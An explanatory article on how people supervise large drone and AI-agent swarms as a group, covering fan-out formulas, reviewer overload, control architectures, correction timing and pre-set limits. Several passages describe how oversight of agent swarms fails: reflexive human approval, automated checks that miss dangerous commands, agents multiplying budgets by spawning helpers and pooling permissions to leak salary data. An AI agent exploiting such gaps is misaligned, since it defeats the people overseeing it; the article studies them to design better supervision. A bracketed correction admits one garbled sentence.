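# Human supervision of large autonomous swarms at the level of the group

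## What is a swarm, and what does it mean to supervise it as a whole?

A swarm is a group of many autonomous machines or programs, called its members, that coordinate on a common task. The members may be drones searching a stretch of coast, small wheeled robots in a laboratory, or AI agents that divide up the work of rewriting a large piece of software. The person who directs and watches the swarm while it runs is its supervisor, though military writers usually say "operator". A pilot can follow everything a single remote-controlled aircraft does, but nobody can follow several hundred members acting at once. In swarm-level supervision, the supervisor therefore sets a goal for the group, limits where and how long it may act, and watches how it behaves overall, without following each member.

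### What makes a group a swarm

Experts have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) proposed a working definition of a swarm as a multi-robot system whose robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". This definition emphasizes coordination. Size is a poor test, since some experts accept two robots as a swarm and others want at least forty. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chipmaker Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, a record at the time. Although the drones looked like a swarm, they probably did not meet the working definition, because an external computer commanded every drone and the drones made no decisions themselves.

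Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes swarms from ordinary multi-robot systems by how people control them. People steer a whole swarm, or parts of it, collectively, rather than controlling every machine separately. If twenty pilots fly twenty drones at the same depot, the attack may overwhelm the defenders, but the drones do not coordinate with one another, and Verbruggen would call them at most a "proto-swarm". Many roboticists also refuse to call a group a swarm if one central planner assigns all the tasks. Verbruggen includes such groups, following the usage in policy debates. This wider definition makes sense for questions of supervision, because the person in charge faces the same large group of machines either way.

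### Local rules and emergent behaviour

Imagine forty drones crossing a valley. Each runs the same short program: keep at least five metres from the nearest drone, match the average heading of the drones nearby, and close up if the gap widens. No drone has a map of the flock. When the drones in front turn to avoid a hillside, those just behind turn to match them, and the turn spreads back through the group. A tall mast may split the flock into two streams that rejoin on the far side, although the program contains no instruction to split or rejoin. This is emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions among members and that nobody programmed into any of them. Bird flocks seem to work similarly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the evidence strongly suggests each bird responds to what its neighbours are doing, even though the flock looks as if a leader were steering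 it.

A smaller case allows an exact answer. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, described a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers can run their own programs on up to twenty miniature wheeled robots. In one demonstration six robots had to meet, and each exchanged information with only two others, so that the links formed a ring. Write xᵢ for the position of robot i and vᵢ for its velocity. The rule was

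vᵢ = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over the neighbours j of robot i.

With two neighbours, this moves each robot towards the midpoint between them, faster the further away it is. Robot i's pull towards robot j is equal and opposite to robot j's pull towards robot i, so the pulls sum to zero and the group's average position stays fixed. Since the robots also converge, in the idealised model all six meet at the average of their starting points, although none of them calculates it.

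Verbruggen reports that it is usually hard to tell which rule for the members will produce which pattern in the group, and that engineers mostly find a suitable rule through repeated experiments with small changes to the program. A supervisor may therefore see a pattern clearly but be unable to find its cause in the code.

### Swarms of software agents

An agent swarm is made up of software agents built on language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code. Each agent receives a goal in words and works towards it in steps, such as searching for information, running programs, editing files and sending messages. A company might use several hundred agents to modernise an old accounting system. Some would divide up the work, others would rewrite files, and others would test the results.

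Much of this resembles the flock of drones. There are too many members to follow, they act faster than a person can read, and the group's behavior depends on how members affect one another. If one agent wrongly reports that a file is safe to delete, others may build on the report, and the mistake spreads much as a turn spreads through a flock. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages, as when one changes a shared file and another reads it an hour later. Termites coordinate in a similar way by responding to the state of the mound they are building.

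Drone swarms and swarms of software agents also differ in ways that affect supervision, so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other. A drone has to be manufactured and charged, while anyone running an agent swarm can copy a member in seconds, including its faults. Drones mostly exchange positions, speeds and status signals. Agents exchange sentences, which a supervisor can read, but which can also spread a bad argument or a false claim from one member to the next. Agents usually leave a text record of their instructions and messages as well, though a thousand agents produce far more text than one person can read. A supervisor can see on a map that a flock of drones has split in two, but an agent swarm has no shape in space, so a split has to be detected in some other way.

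### The levels at which a person can act

The Robotarium lets people control the same robots at different levels. At the lowest level that Pickem and colleagues describe, a user sets the wheel speeds of an individual robot. At a higher level, the user gives a robot a destination and software does the steering. Many swarm algorithms treat a robot as a point that can move in any direction, which a two-wheeled robot cannot do, so another layer translates their commands into movements the robot can make.

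Above that, the user deals less with individual robots. The user can ask for a formation and influence how many robots take part, but not necessarily which ones. Or the user can choose a behaviour, such as meeting at one place, and treat the robots as interchangeable. At the top level, the user commands the whole collective without regard to individuals.

An experiment in covering an area shows what this top level is like. A person held their hands over a motion sensor, and the positions of the fingers marked the parts of the floor that mattered most. The software turned these into a density φ(q), the importance of each point q on the floor, and the robots moved so as to keep down the cost

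H = Σᵢ ∫ ‖q − xᵢ‖² φ(q) dq,

where each robot i answers for the points that lie closer to it than to any other robot. The cost is high when an important point is far from its nearest robot, so the robots drift towards the places that matter while still dividing the floor among themselves. Twelve robots gathered in two clusters where the person wanted them. The person had never told any robot which cluster to join.

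The levels carry over to agent swarms, with some stretching. The commands in this table are invented examples.

| Level | Drone swarm | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| One member | Drone 17, climb to 80 metres | Change one agent's instructions |
| Subgroup | Ten drones, search the north bank | Agents testing payroll, move to invoicing |
| Formation | Form a line two kilometres wide | Set which agents report to which |
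| Behaviour | Stop searching and return | Stop writing code and check what exists |
| Whole swarm | Find the boat before dusk, stay east of the river | Update the system by Friday, within a fixed budget |

Most of these commands are forms of supervisory control, in which the person sets goals and limits, monitors the machine, and steps in when necessary, while the machine's software works out the details from moment to moment. Under direct control, the person steers the machine. Verbruggen notes that supervisory control takes less intensive attention and leaves more attention for the wider situation, which makes it easier to run several machines at once. A person can supervise each machine separately, for example by giving six drones six different destinations, whereas swarm-level supervision applies supervisory control to the group as a whole.

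A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops at some step, typically before it uses force, and waits for their approval. A person is "on the loop" if the machine carries on by itself while they watch and can intervene. The definition of swarming in a US Air Force paper quoted in Geopolitical Monitor's *Warfare Evolved* allows either arrangement, requiring "an operator on or in the loop".

Neither phrase specifies the level at which the person acts. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a person who chooses a target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it. The swarm's software then selects the drones for the strike by distance and payload. The person is in the loop for the attack but not for the choice of drones. This may or may not amount to meaningful human control, the disputed demand that people keep enough control over a machine's acts to answer for them.

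### The claim that control must move to the swarm

By March 2015, *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) had made the central claim about supervising large swarms, that as the number of elements grows, human control "must shift increasingly to the swarm as a whole". Its examples were a planned mock dogfight between two groups of fifty drones and a Harvard swarm of more than a thousand simple robots. Scharre had several methods of control in mind. A commander might work out a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, set only a task such as finding enemy targets, or change the goals and preferences on which the members act.

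Scharre also described a way to delay the shift. If a swarm is too much for one person, several people can share it. They can split it into smaller groups, or divide the work so that one person monitors the health of the vehicles, another sets goals and a third approves the use of force. The "must" in the claim therefore assumes a limited number of people. More staff could keep control closer to the individual machine, but the swarm would then lose part of its appeal, which was to field more machines with the same personnel.

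Five years later Ekelhof and Persi Paoli repeated the claim almost word for word and added that control has to shift to the whole swarm if it is to remain effective. They also went further in their summary, which calls direct control of individual members both impossible and counterproductive. Elsewhere the study calls it only "most likely" impossible, and UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a short brief by the same two authors, includes the same qualification. The study's conclusions are expert judgement, based on published literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists at a time when no military swarm was in operation. It gives no number of members at which control has to shift. Such a number would be hard to give because, according to the study, controllability depends on information flow, each machine's abilities and the system's design as well as on size.

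Some people argue that no one could appropriately control a swarm as a whole, because swarms are inherently unpredictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that this may be true in some circumstances, but not that it follows from the technology. Verbruggen argues that a swarm physically consists only of its members, so there is no swarm to command. This objection is less sweeping, but I think it is more telling.

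[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Verbruggen raises a less sweeping but more telling difficulty: physically there is no swarm to command, only members." Several repeat mentions of sources above also lack their markers.]

A supervisor can influence a swarm by changing the settings its members act on, steering a few members, or altering their surroundings. These methods change the group's behaviour indirectly, so a supervisor who controls the swarm as a whole depends on the control architecture, the scheme that turns a command for the group into actions by its members.

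### Swarm sizes in 2026

Much military practice has not yet reached even two drones per person. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) described the current American model as at least one trained operator per drone for all but the most basic tasks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is seeking software that would let people task a fleet in plain language by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities. In November, the Pentagon announced progress on this program, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

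The largest figures for drones per operator come from China. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) recounts a state television report from January that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, cautioned that "controlling" a swarm from one screen typically means acting as a mission commander. A state-owned electronics group claims 96 drones for one person, and *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes its engineers as saying that the drones can complete a mission with no signal. If so, the operator has no control while the link is down. India's figure of 50 drones is not yet a result but a requirement in a tender, reported in *Post-Sindoor, DRDO eyes jam-proof desi swarm with 50 drones, one operator* (Rana, 2026).

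Numbers from combat are much smaller. An officer quoted in an earlier issue of the newsletter *Ukraine's Arms Monitor* said that his unit typically used three drones together, that others had used up to eight, and that tests had involved 25. The software cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three, so there was still about one person per drone. Fink and Westlake (2026) report in *NATO Drones* that such software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they develop it themselves. Ukrainian officials quoted in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* described drone swarms as still in testing, and *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence institute RUSI, refers to Ukraine's lack of battlefield swarming. Part of the disagreement is over the word "swarm", which RUSI reserves for drones that react to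 new situations together and without instruction.

Several hundred agents are easier to assemble than several hundred drones because they need only computing power, not airframes or launch sites. They are also harder to count, because membership can change by the minute as agents start helpers that finish a task and disappear. A figure for the agents used on a job may include all those started over a day or only those running at the same moment. Only the second figure is comparable to a count of drones in the air.

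## Why can one person not supervise every member?

A supervisor following every member of a swarm has to attend to them one at a time while the others run alone. This works only if each member can run safely alone for much longer than the supervisor needs to deal with it. Human-robot interaction researchers turned this into a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can attend to at an acceptable standard.

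### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from the share of a person's time that one robot takes. A remote-controlled robot that fails as soon as its driver looks away takes nearly all of it, while a robot that can drive itself to the next turning takes much less. If a robot needs a quarter of someone's time, that person can run four of them. The number of robots one person can run, called fan-out, is therefore one divided by the share. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure this number and uses the equation to infer the effort a robot demands.

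Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined the two times behind the share. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

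The fraction counts the other robots the supervisor can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the 1 is the first robot. Suppose each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and then runs safely for 100 seconds. In those 100 seconds the supervisor has time for five others, so fan-out is 100/20 + 1 = 6. With seven robots, the supervisor gets back to the first one 20 seconds too late.

The supervisor in the example can handle at most six robots, because six robots at 20 seconds each fill the whole two-minute round and leave no time to think about anything else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the supervisor should take only four robots, which fill 80 of the 120 seconds.

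### Time lost in waiting

The formula also assumes that the supervisor turns to a robot the moment it needs help. In practice the supervisor may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If robots in the example wait 30 seconds on average, fan-out falls to 100/50 + 1 = 3. The supervisor can manage only half as many robots as before, even though the robots are no less capable and the supervisor handles each one just as quickly.

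Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits with 12 participants, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed a preset plan, which participants changed when something unexpected happened. The software had four levels of automation, ranging from a version that displayed a table of times to one that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that arose because the participant had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds.

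Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Participants whose software warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes struggled with their four drones because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the mission. Most of the delay came from people failing to notice problems, which faster controls would do little to fix.

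### When members depend on one another

Both formulas assume that one robot's performance does not affect another's. A swarm breaks this assumption because its members coordinate. Fan-out therefore describes an easier job than supervising each member of a swarm, where the operator must also manage the effects members have on one another.

The survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) compares such jobs by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, n. It uses the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of programs.

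If robots search separate areas, each needs the same attention, so the supervisor's effort grows in proportion to their number, written O(n). The same is true of approving weapon releases one by one, and fan-out is a special case of this pattern. Effort stays constant, O(1), when the supervisor draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it up and avoid collisions by themselves, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. But if the supervisor has to coordinate several robots pushing one box, each correction to one robot creates work with the others, and effort grows faster than their number, O(>n).

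A person's attention is finite, so a swarm can grow indefinitely under one supervisor only if the effort of supervising it stays constant as members are added. Kolling and colleagues do not claim that this is always possible. When a supervisor splits the swarm and gives the parts separate orders, the effort required is somewhere between constant and proportional to the swarm's size, or possibly greater.

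Dependence between members can add up quickly because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of members. Each of n members can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Members | Possible pairs | Links if each member has six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,000 |

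A supervisor who spent one second checking each pair of members would need 45 seconds for a swarm of ten, 83 minutes for a hundred, and almost six days for a thousand.

Many drone swarms are closer to the right-hand column because each drone reacts only to those nearby. The number of links then grows in proportion to the number of drones, though the links keep changing as the drones move. An agent swarm may be closer to the middle column. If all the agents can read and edit the same files, any agent can affect any other, and the supervisor cannot use proximity to rule out an interaction between two of them.

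### Speed and bandwidth

Some events are over before a person can react. Two drones five metres apart that approach each other at a combined 30 metres per second will collide in a sixth of a second. The drones' own software has to prevent such collisions, even when there are few drones and the supervisor is attentive.

The radio link also limits supervision. Kolling and colleagues conclude from the literature that swarms have less bandwidth and longer delays than other robot systems, and that their reports arrive at different times. If a thousand drones each sent video at two megabits per second, the link would have to carry two gigabits per second, and someone would have to watch a thousand video feeds.

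More data about each member may not help. The survey describes an experiment in which people guided a simulated swarm in a foraging task. Those who received only the group's average position and heading did about as well as those who received every robot's position. In a third condition, people saw one robot's position at a time, which gave them much less information. The experiment covered only one task, and a supervisor looking for one faulty robot would probably need more than an average.

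### The sum for an agent swarm

With software agents, the limit is easier to calculate in terms of review. If n agents each take a actions per hour, and a person needs m minutes to check one action, then checking everything requires

n × a × m / 60 reviewers.

Suppose that 300 agents each take 40 actions per hour, such as editing a file or running a command, and that a reviewer needs one minute to check each action. The swarm would take 12,000 actions per hour, enough to occupy 200 reviewers. If a single reviewer had to approve every action in advance, an hour of the swarm's work would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. If the agents did not wait for approval, the reviewer could check only one action in 200.

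Checking only the riskiest 5% would still take ten people. One minute per edit is also optimistic when an edit's effect depends on what twenty other agents have just done.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) also concludes, without a calculation, that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. The supervisor therefore has to decide which agents and which kinds of behaviour deserve scrutiny.

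### What overload does to reviewers

The calculation overstates how much one person can supervise because it treats every minute of review as equally careful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than their reviewers can meaningfully check. Reviewers then fall into automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop forming an independent view. Repeated requests also tire them until they approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

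According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's software agent for programmers, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

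Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it used them to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own code, but that would not obviously explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on. Each person in the test supervised one agent, and a swarm would overload them in the same way far sooner. If every action in the example above required permission, 50 requests would arrive in 15 seconds.

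In the same data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, which would favour supervision at a higher level. But users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate does not prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

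Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm to supervisors outlasts a tiring session, because people who rely on agents get less practice at the work itself and gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts. The long-term effect is therefore less certain than the short-term one.

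Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking it, for example by how long requests wait and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents gives up some of the speed that people use a swarm for.

### Why there is no fixed number

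How many members one person can supervise individually depends on the task, the machine and the standard of performance, so there is no fixed limit. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo report in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* that practice ranges from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots, and that the higher figures depend on more automation. In software, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks them when necessary.

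The same robot can have different neglect times. Olsen and Goodrich point out that it will need help sooner on cluttered ground, and that a person who distrusts it will step in earlier. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this hardly helps if the aim is to arrive quickly. Accepting worse performance can therefore raise the reported fan-out without any improvement in the robot.

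In the Chinese test, one soldier reportedly controlled more than 200 drones. If each drone had needed 20 seconds of attention, then by the formula a fan-out of 200 would have required a neglect time of 199 × 20 seconds, or about 66 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly. The soldier was almost certainly directing the drones as a group, or giving each one far less than 20 seconds.

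Better automation can greatly raise fan-out, and the formula sets no upper limit, but a supervisor must still divide their attention among the members. A person who divides an hour equally among 200 members has 18 seconds for each, and with 1,000 members has 3.6 seconds. I think this is the strongest form of the argument because it does not depend on any estimate of neglect time. The supervisor of a large enough swarm may still be responsible for every member but cannot know much about what each one is doing.

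### More supervisors or AI assistants

An organisation could instead hire more people. If each supervised six drones, a thousand drones would need 167 supervisors. Kolling and colleagues note that adding people in proportion to the number of robots works when the robots are independent. If the drones depend on one another, the supervisors have to coordinate too, and 167 people form 13,861 possible pairs. A hierarchy would require fewer conversations. With at most six people under each leader, it would need 28 team leaders, five people above them and one commander. The commander would know the drones only through other people's summaries, and so would be supervising the swarm as a whole.

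Whetten and colleagues had 48 participants, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, use six robots to search simulated buildings for bombs. In a harder version, participants also had eight robots to clear mines. Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, a pair together cleared about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person.

People in pairs reported less mental effort than people working alone and had more attention left for a side task. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in mines cleared mainly to the task rather than to the effort of coordinating, because the remaining mines became harder to find once the obvious ones had gone. Pairs cleared more mines when one partner concentrated on them, which suggests that dividing the work by type can help. The experiment had only two people per team, so it provides little evidence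 about coordinating 167.

AI assistants look more promising, because an organisation can add them as easily as it adds agents. In Anthropic's test, the automated check was clearly better than the human testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. But if one in every thousand actions in the example swarm were dangerous, a check with that detection rate would still miss more than one of the 12 dangerous actions each hour.

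An assistant also leaves some decisions to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and in a large swarm such cases could form their own queue. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but object that explanations and logs are useful only to people who still have the attention and skill to use them. The supervisor would also have to judge whether the assistant was working properly, including on actions it had allowed and nobody had seen. How much AI monitors and random sampling can help with this depends on what a view of the group hides.

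## How does a person direct, correct and stop a whole swarm?

Suppose a river has flooded part of a town, and one supervisor has sixty drones to find people stranded on roofs before dark. The supervisor orders the drones to search the district and report anyone they find. The order doesn't specify which drone takes which street, how low each one flies, or what happens when two arrive over the same roof. Software has to determine these details, and how it does so affects how easily the supervisor can correct or stop the search later.

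UNIDIR divides the process of directing a swarm into three stages. Command is what the person tells the swarm, such as a goal, a specific plan or the name of a behaviour stored in the drones' memory. Control is how tasks then reach the drones, and coordination is how the drones carry them out together.

### From one order to sixty drones

UNIDIR describes four control architectures. Applied to the flooded district, they divide the decisions as follows.

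| Architecture | Where the order goes | What the supervisor decides | What the group's software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | To one drone, which gives every other drone its task | The goal and the limits | The central drone assigns all the streets |
| Hierarchical | To a few leaders, which direct squads | The goal, and perhaps each leader's sector | Leaders divide their sectors among their squads |
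| Ensemble | To all the drones as a single group | The goal and the limits | Each drone works out its own part |
| Behavioural | To all the drones, as the name of a stored behaviour | Which behaviour runs, and when | How each drone carries the behaviour out |

Under centralised control of a 60-drone swarm, one drone holds the whole plan, so the supervisor can inspect and change it in one place. But if that drone crashes, the other 59 stop receiving tasks. In a hierarchy, losing a leader disables only its squad, and the supervisor can redirect one squad without disturbing the rest.

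Under ensemble control, the search continues if any one drone crashes, but the supervisor cannot read a complete plan from any drone because none holds one. Behavioural control leaves many decisions to the engineers who wrote the stored behaviours. The supervisor can start only those behaviours, such as "spread out and search".

In a leader-follower swarm, the drones coordinate by following one leader's path or taking tasks from it. The supervisor can control the route by directing the leader, while the followers' software handles spacing and collision avoidance.

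In a swarm that uses consensus algorithms, the drones exchange messages until they agree, by voting or by auction. For example, when one drone reports an unsearched block, each nearby drone might bid the number of minutes it would need to get there, and the lowest bidder would go. People decide beforehand what a bid measures.

A utility function gives each possible action a score, and the swarm takes the action with the highest one. Suppose each drone scores a block of houses as

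score = w × p − m,

where p is the estimated chance that somebody there needs help, m is the flight time in minutes, and w is a weight that the supervisor sets. A nearby block has p = 0.1 and m = 1, while a distant estate has p = 0.3 and m = 4. With w = 20, the block scores 1 and the estate 2, so the drone flies to the estate. With w = 10, the scores are 0 and −1, and the drone stays close. The supervisor has decided how far the swarm should go for a likelier find, but has not chosen between the two places.

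Coordination can also be emergent, as in the flock from the first section, where each drone reacts only to its neighbours. UNIDIR compares this to a jazz ensemble. The supervisor can still set the goal and the limits, but the drones divide the streets among themselves during the flight and may divide them differently the next time.

### Four ways to change course

Twenty minutes into the search, a caller reports people trapped near a school in the north. The drones have no access to this information. Kolling and colleagues give such outside information as one reason to have a human operator, and they sort the ways an operator can influence a swarm into four types.

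The supervisor can choose a behaviour for the swarm, such as switching it from "spread out" to "gather at this point". This puts little load on the radio network because one short message is enough. It works well if the drones can handle everything between orders themselves and the supervisor knows what each behaviour looks like in practice.

A person can also direct a swarm by changing the parameters its members follow, such as the distance they keep from one another. In one model of animal groups, each animal moves away from very close neighbours, aligns with those a little further off and moves towards those further still. The same rules produce four patterns, including a rotating ring, depending on the sizes of these three zones and the animals' starting positions. Engineers mostly adjust such parameters while designing a swarm, and the survey found little research on people adjusting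 them during a mission.

The supervisor can also change the environment, usually a virtual one. A beacon placed on the map at the school would attract any drone that came near. Unlike a broadcast order, a beacon works only in one place and keeps working until it fades or someone removes it. In one simulation described in the survey, operators guided up to 50,000 robots with virtual versions of the scent trails that ants leave. In a foraging experiment, however, untrained operators did better by choosing behaviours than by placing beacons.

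Finally, the supervisor can steer a few selected drones as leaders and let their influence spread. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, compared two ways of doing this. With explicit leadership, robots recognise an instruction as the leader's and pass it on unchanged. With tacit leadership, they cannot tell leaders from other robots, and they average what their neighbours are doing. In the example shown, the explicit instruction spread in 20 rounds of messages, while averaging took 4,000. At ten rounds per second, the first would take two seconds and the second almost seven minutes.

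According to Sycara, tacit leadership, with its slow averaging, tolerates errors better and adjusts more closely to local conditions. Explicit leadership is faster and follows the operator's intention more accurately, even when that intention is mistaken.

The supervisor in the example may want only twenty of the sixty drones at the school. This would split the swarm into two groups, which take more effort to supervise, as the previous section described. Kolling and colleagues expect most real tasks to involve such splits.

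### Why a quick correction can make things worse

A swarm takes time to settle after each order, so a new order that arrives too early can delay the result, even if it is meant to correct a mistake. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the property that a swarm does better if the supervisor waits before giving the next command, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined it formally in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*.

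When speed is what matters, the definition can be written as follows. Let x(d) be the state of the swarm after it has followed its old order for d more seconds. Let T(x) be the time it needs to reach the new goal if the new order arrives in state x. The total time is then

J(d) = d + T(x(d)).

The present state is neglect benevolent if J(d) < J(0) for some delay d > 0, meaning that waiting shortens the travelling time by more than the length of the wait.

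Suppose the drones are about to fly to a park 1,000 metres up a straight road, and the supervisor now wants them at a school 500 metres up the same road. To keep the calculation short, we treat the flock as one point whose speed is proportional to the distance left, as with the meeting robots in the first section. If it covers 2% of that distance per second, it starts towards the park at 20 metres per second and slows as it approaches. It counts as having arrived at the school when it is within 10 metres.

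If the supervisor gives the new order immediately, the distance to the school shrinks from 500 metres to 10 in ln(500/10)/0.02 = 196 seconds. The table compares this with two later orders.

| Delay before the new order | Position when it arrives | Further time needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | 196 seconds | 196 seconds |
| 35 seconds | 503 metres | 0 seconds | 35 seconds |
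| 60 seconds | 699 metres | 150 seconds | 210 seconds |

The drones were already moving past the school under the old order, and faster than they would have under the new one. A supervisor with a one-minute deadline would meet it by waiting 35 seconds before giving the new order, but not by giving it immediately. Waiting too long is even worse than acting immediately, because the drones overshoot and have to come back.

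An engineer could remove the advantage in this example by letting the drones fly to the school at full speed. But Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which, as here, the rate of change is proportional to the distance from a target state. They also provided an algorithm for finding the best time to act. In a simulated change of formation that Sycara presents, the best time to give the order was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early.

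Early orders can also break a swarm apart. In another of Sycara's examples, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them arrived when the order came later. Kolling and colleagues explain that frequent changes of direction can fragment a flock if it has not regained its cohesion between them. A supervisor who sees stragglers and sends another correction may therefore create more stragglers.

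Waiting is not always best either. Kolling and colleagues report that people who gave frequent orders in Walker's search task performed worse, but the abstract by Walker and colleagues describes two equally successful ways of exploiting neglect benevolence. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants learned to time their orders close to the best moment, and that a display of the quantities on which the robots were converging could help.

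Whether waiting helps also depends on what the supervisor is trying to achieve. If the drones are descending towards a power line, waiting doesn't help, even if it would shorten their journey to the school. These studies all concern robots, but an agent swarm may have a similar problem. If a supervisor asks for a new format for a shared file while half the agents are still converting it to the one requested before, the work may take longer than if the supervisor had let them finish first.

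### How much influence should the supervisor have?

A swarm can survive the loss of many members because none of them is essential. But if every member obeys one person, that person's mistake can affect them all. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) call the operator a potential single point of failure and argue that the operator and the swarm should share decisions.

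In one example, a robot swarm modelled on honeybees needs a new base. The operator knows of a coming threat that the robots cannot sense, and places a beacon to draw them away from the danger. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and settle on a poor site nearby. If it is too weak, they may choose an attractive site inside the danger area.

Crandall and colleagues expect that giving the operator more influence will make a swarm less fault-tolerant, by an amount that depends on the design. Their curves for this trade-off are hypothetical. They also designed their controls to limit the operator's influence somewhat. Robots sometimes ignore a beacon, beacons expire, and the operator has to wait before placing another.

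*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, includes a simulation in which hazards surrounded the best site and an operator who did not know about them kept directing robots there. With a weak beacon, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. With a stronger beacon, which also summoned robots from the base, it lost at least 80%.

They then had 36 people each supervise three simulated searches with the stronger type of beacon. Some could place up to eight beacons at once and others only one. When the map was accurate, people with one beacon got the swarm to the best site in 11 of 12 trials, compared with 6 of 12 for those with eight. When the map showed the wrong quality for most sites, people with one beacon succeeded in 7 of 12 trials and those with eight in 11 of 12. People with more beacons were more willing to send robots to check what the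 map showed.

The individual counts are uncertain because each combination had only 12 trials, but the interaction between influence and information was statistically significant. This result also differs from what one might expect from the simulation of the hazards. More influence is dangerous when an operator persists in a false belief, but useful when the operator suspects the map is wrong and investigates. An automatic limiter that had worked best with simulated operators did worst overall with real ones, succeeding in 18 of 36 trials. This was partly because it left people too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

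### Limits set before launch

The supervisor can make some decisions before the drones take off. UNIDIR notes that every operation has limits, such as an area and a period of time, even if they do not directly determine how the swarm behaves within them. In the flooded district, the drones might have to stay within the boundary, keep above the power lines and return by dusk. An armed swarm also needs limits on what it may attack. If each drone checks the limits itself, they still apply when the radio fails, and the supervisor does not have to watch them during the flight.

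For an agent swarm, the corresponding limits are budgets, permissions and caps on the number of agents. They have to apply to the group as well as to each member. Suppose 300 agents may spend $10 each, for a total of $3,000. If each of them can start two helpers with the same allowance, the total rises to $9,000, and if helpers can start their own helpers, the total has no limit. A single budget for the whole job, which every new agent draws on, would prevent this.

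Permissions can combine in a similar way. If one agent can read salary records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records, together they can send the salaries to a stranger. The person who grants permissions therefore has to consider what the agents can do by passing information to one another.

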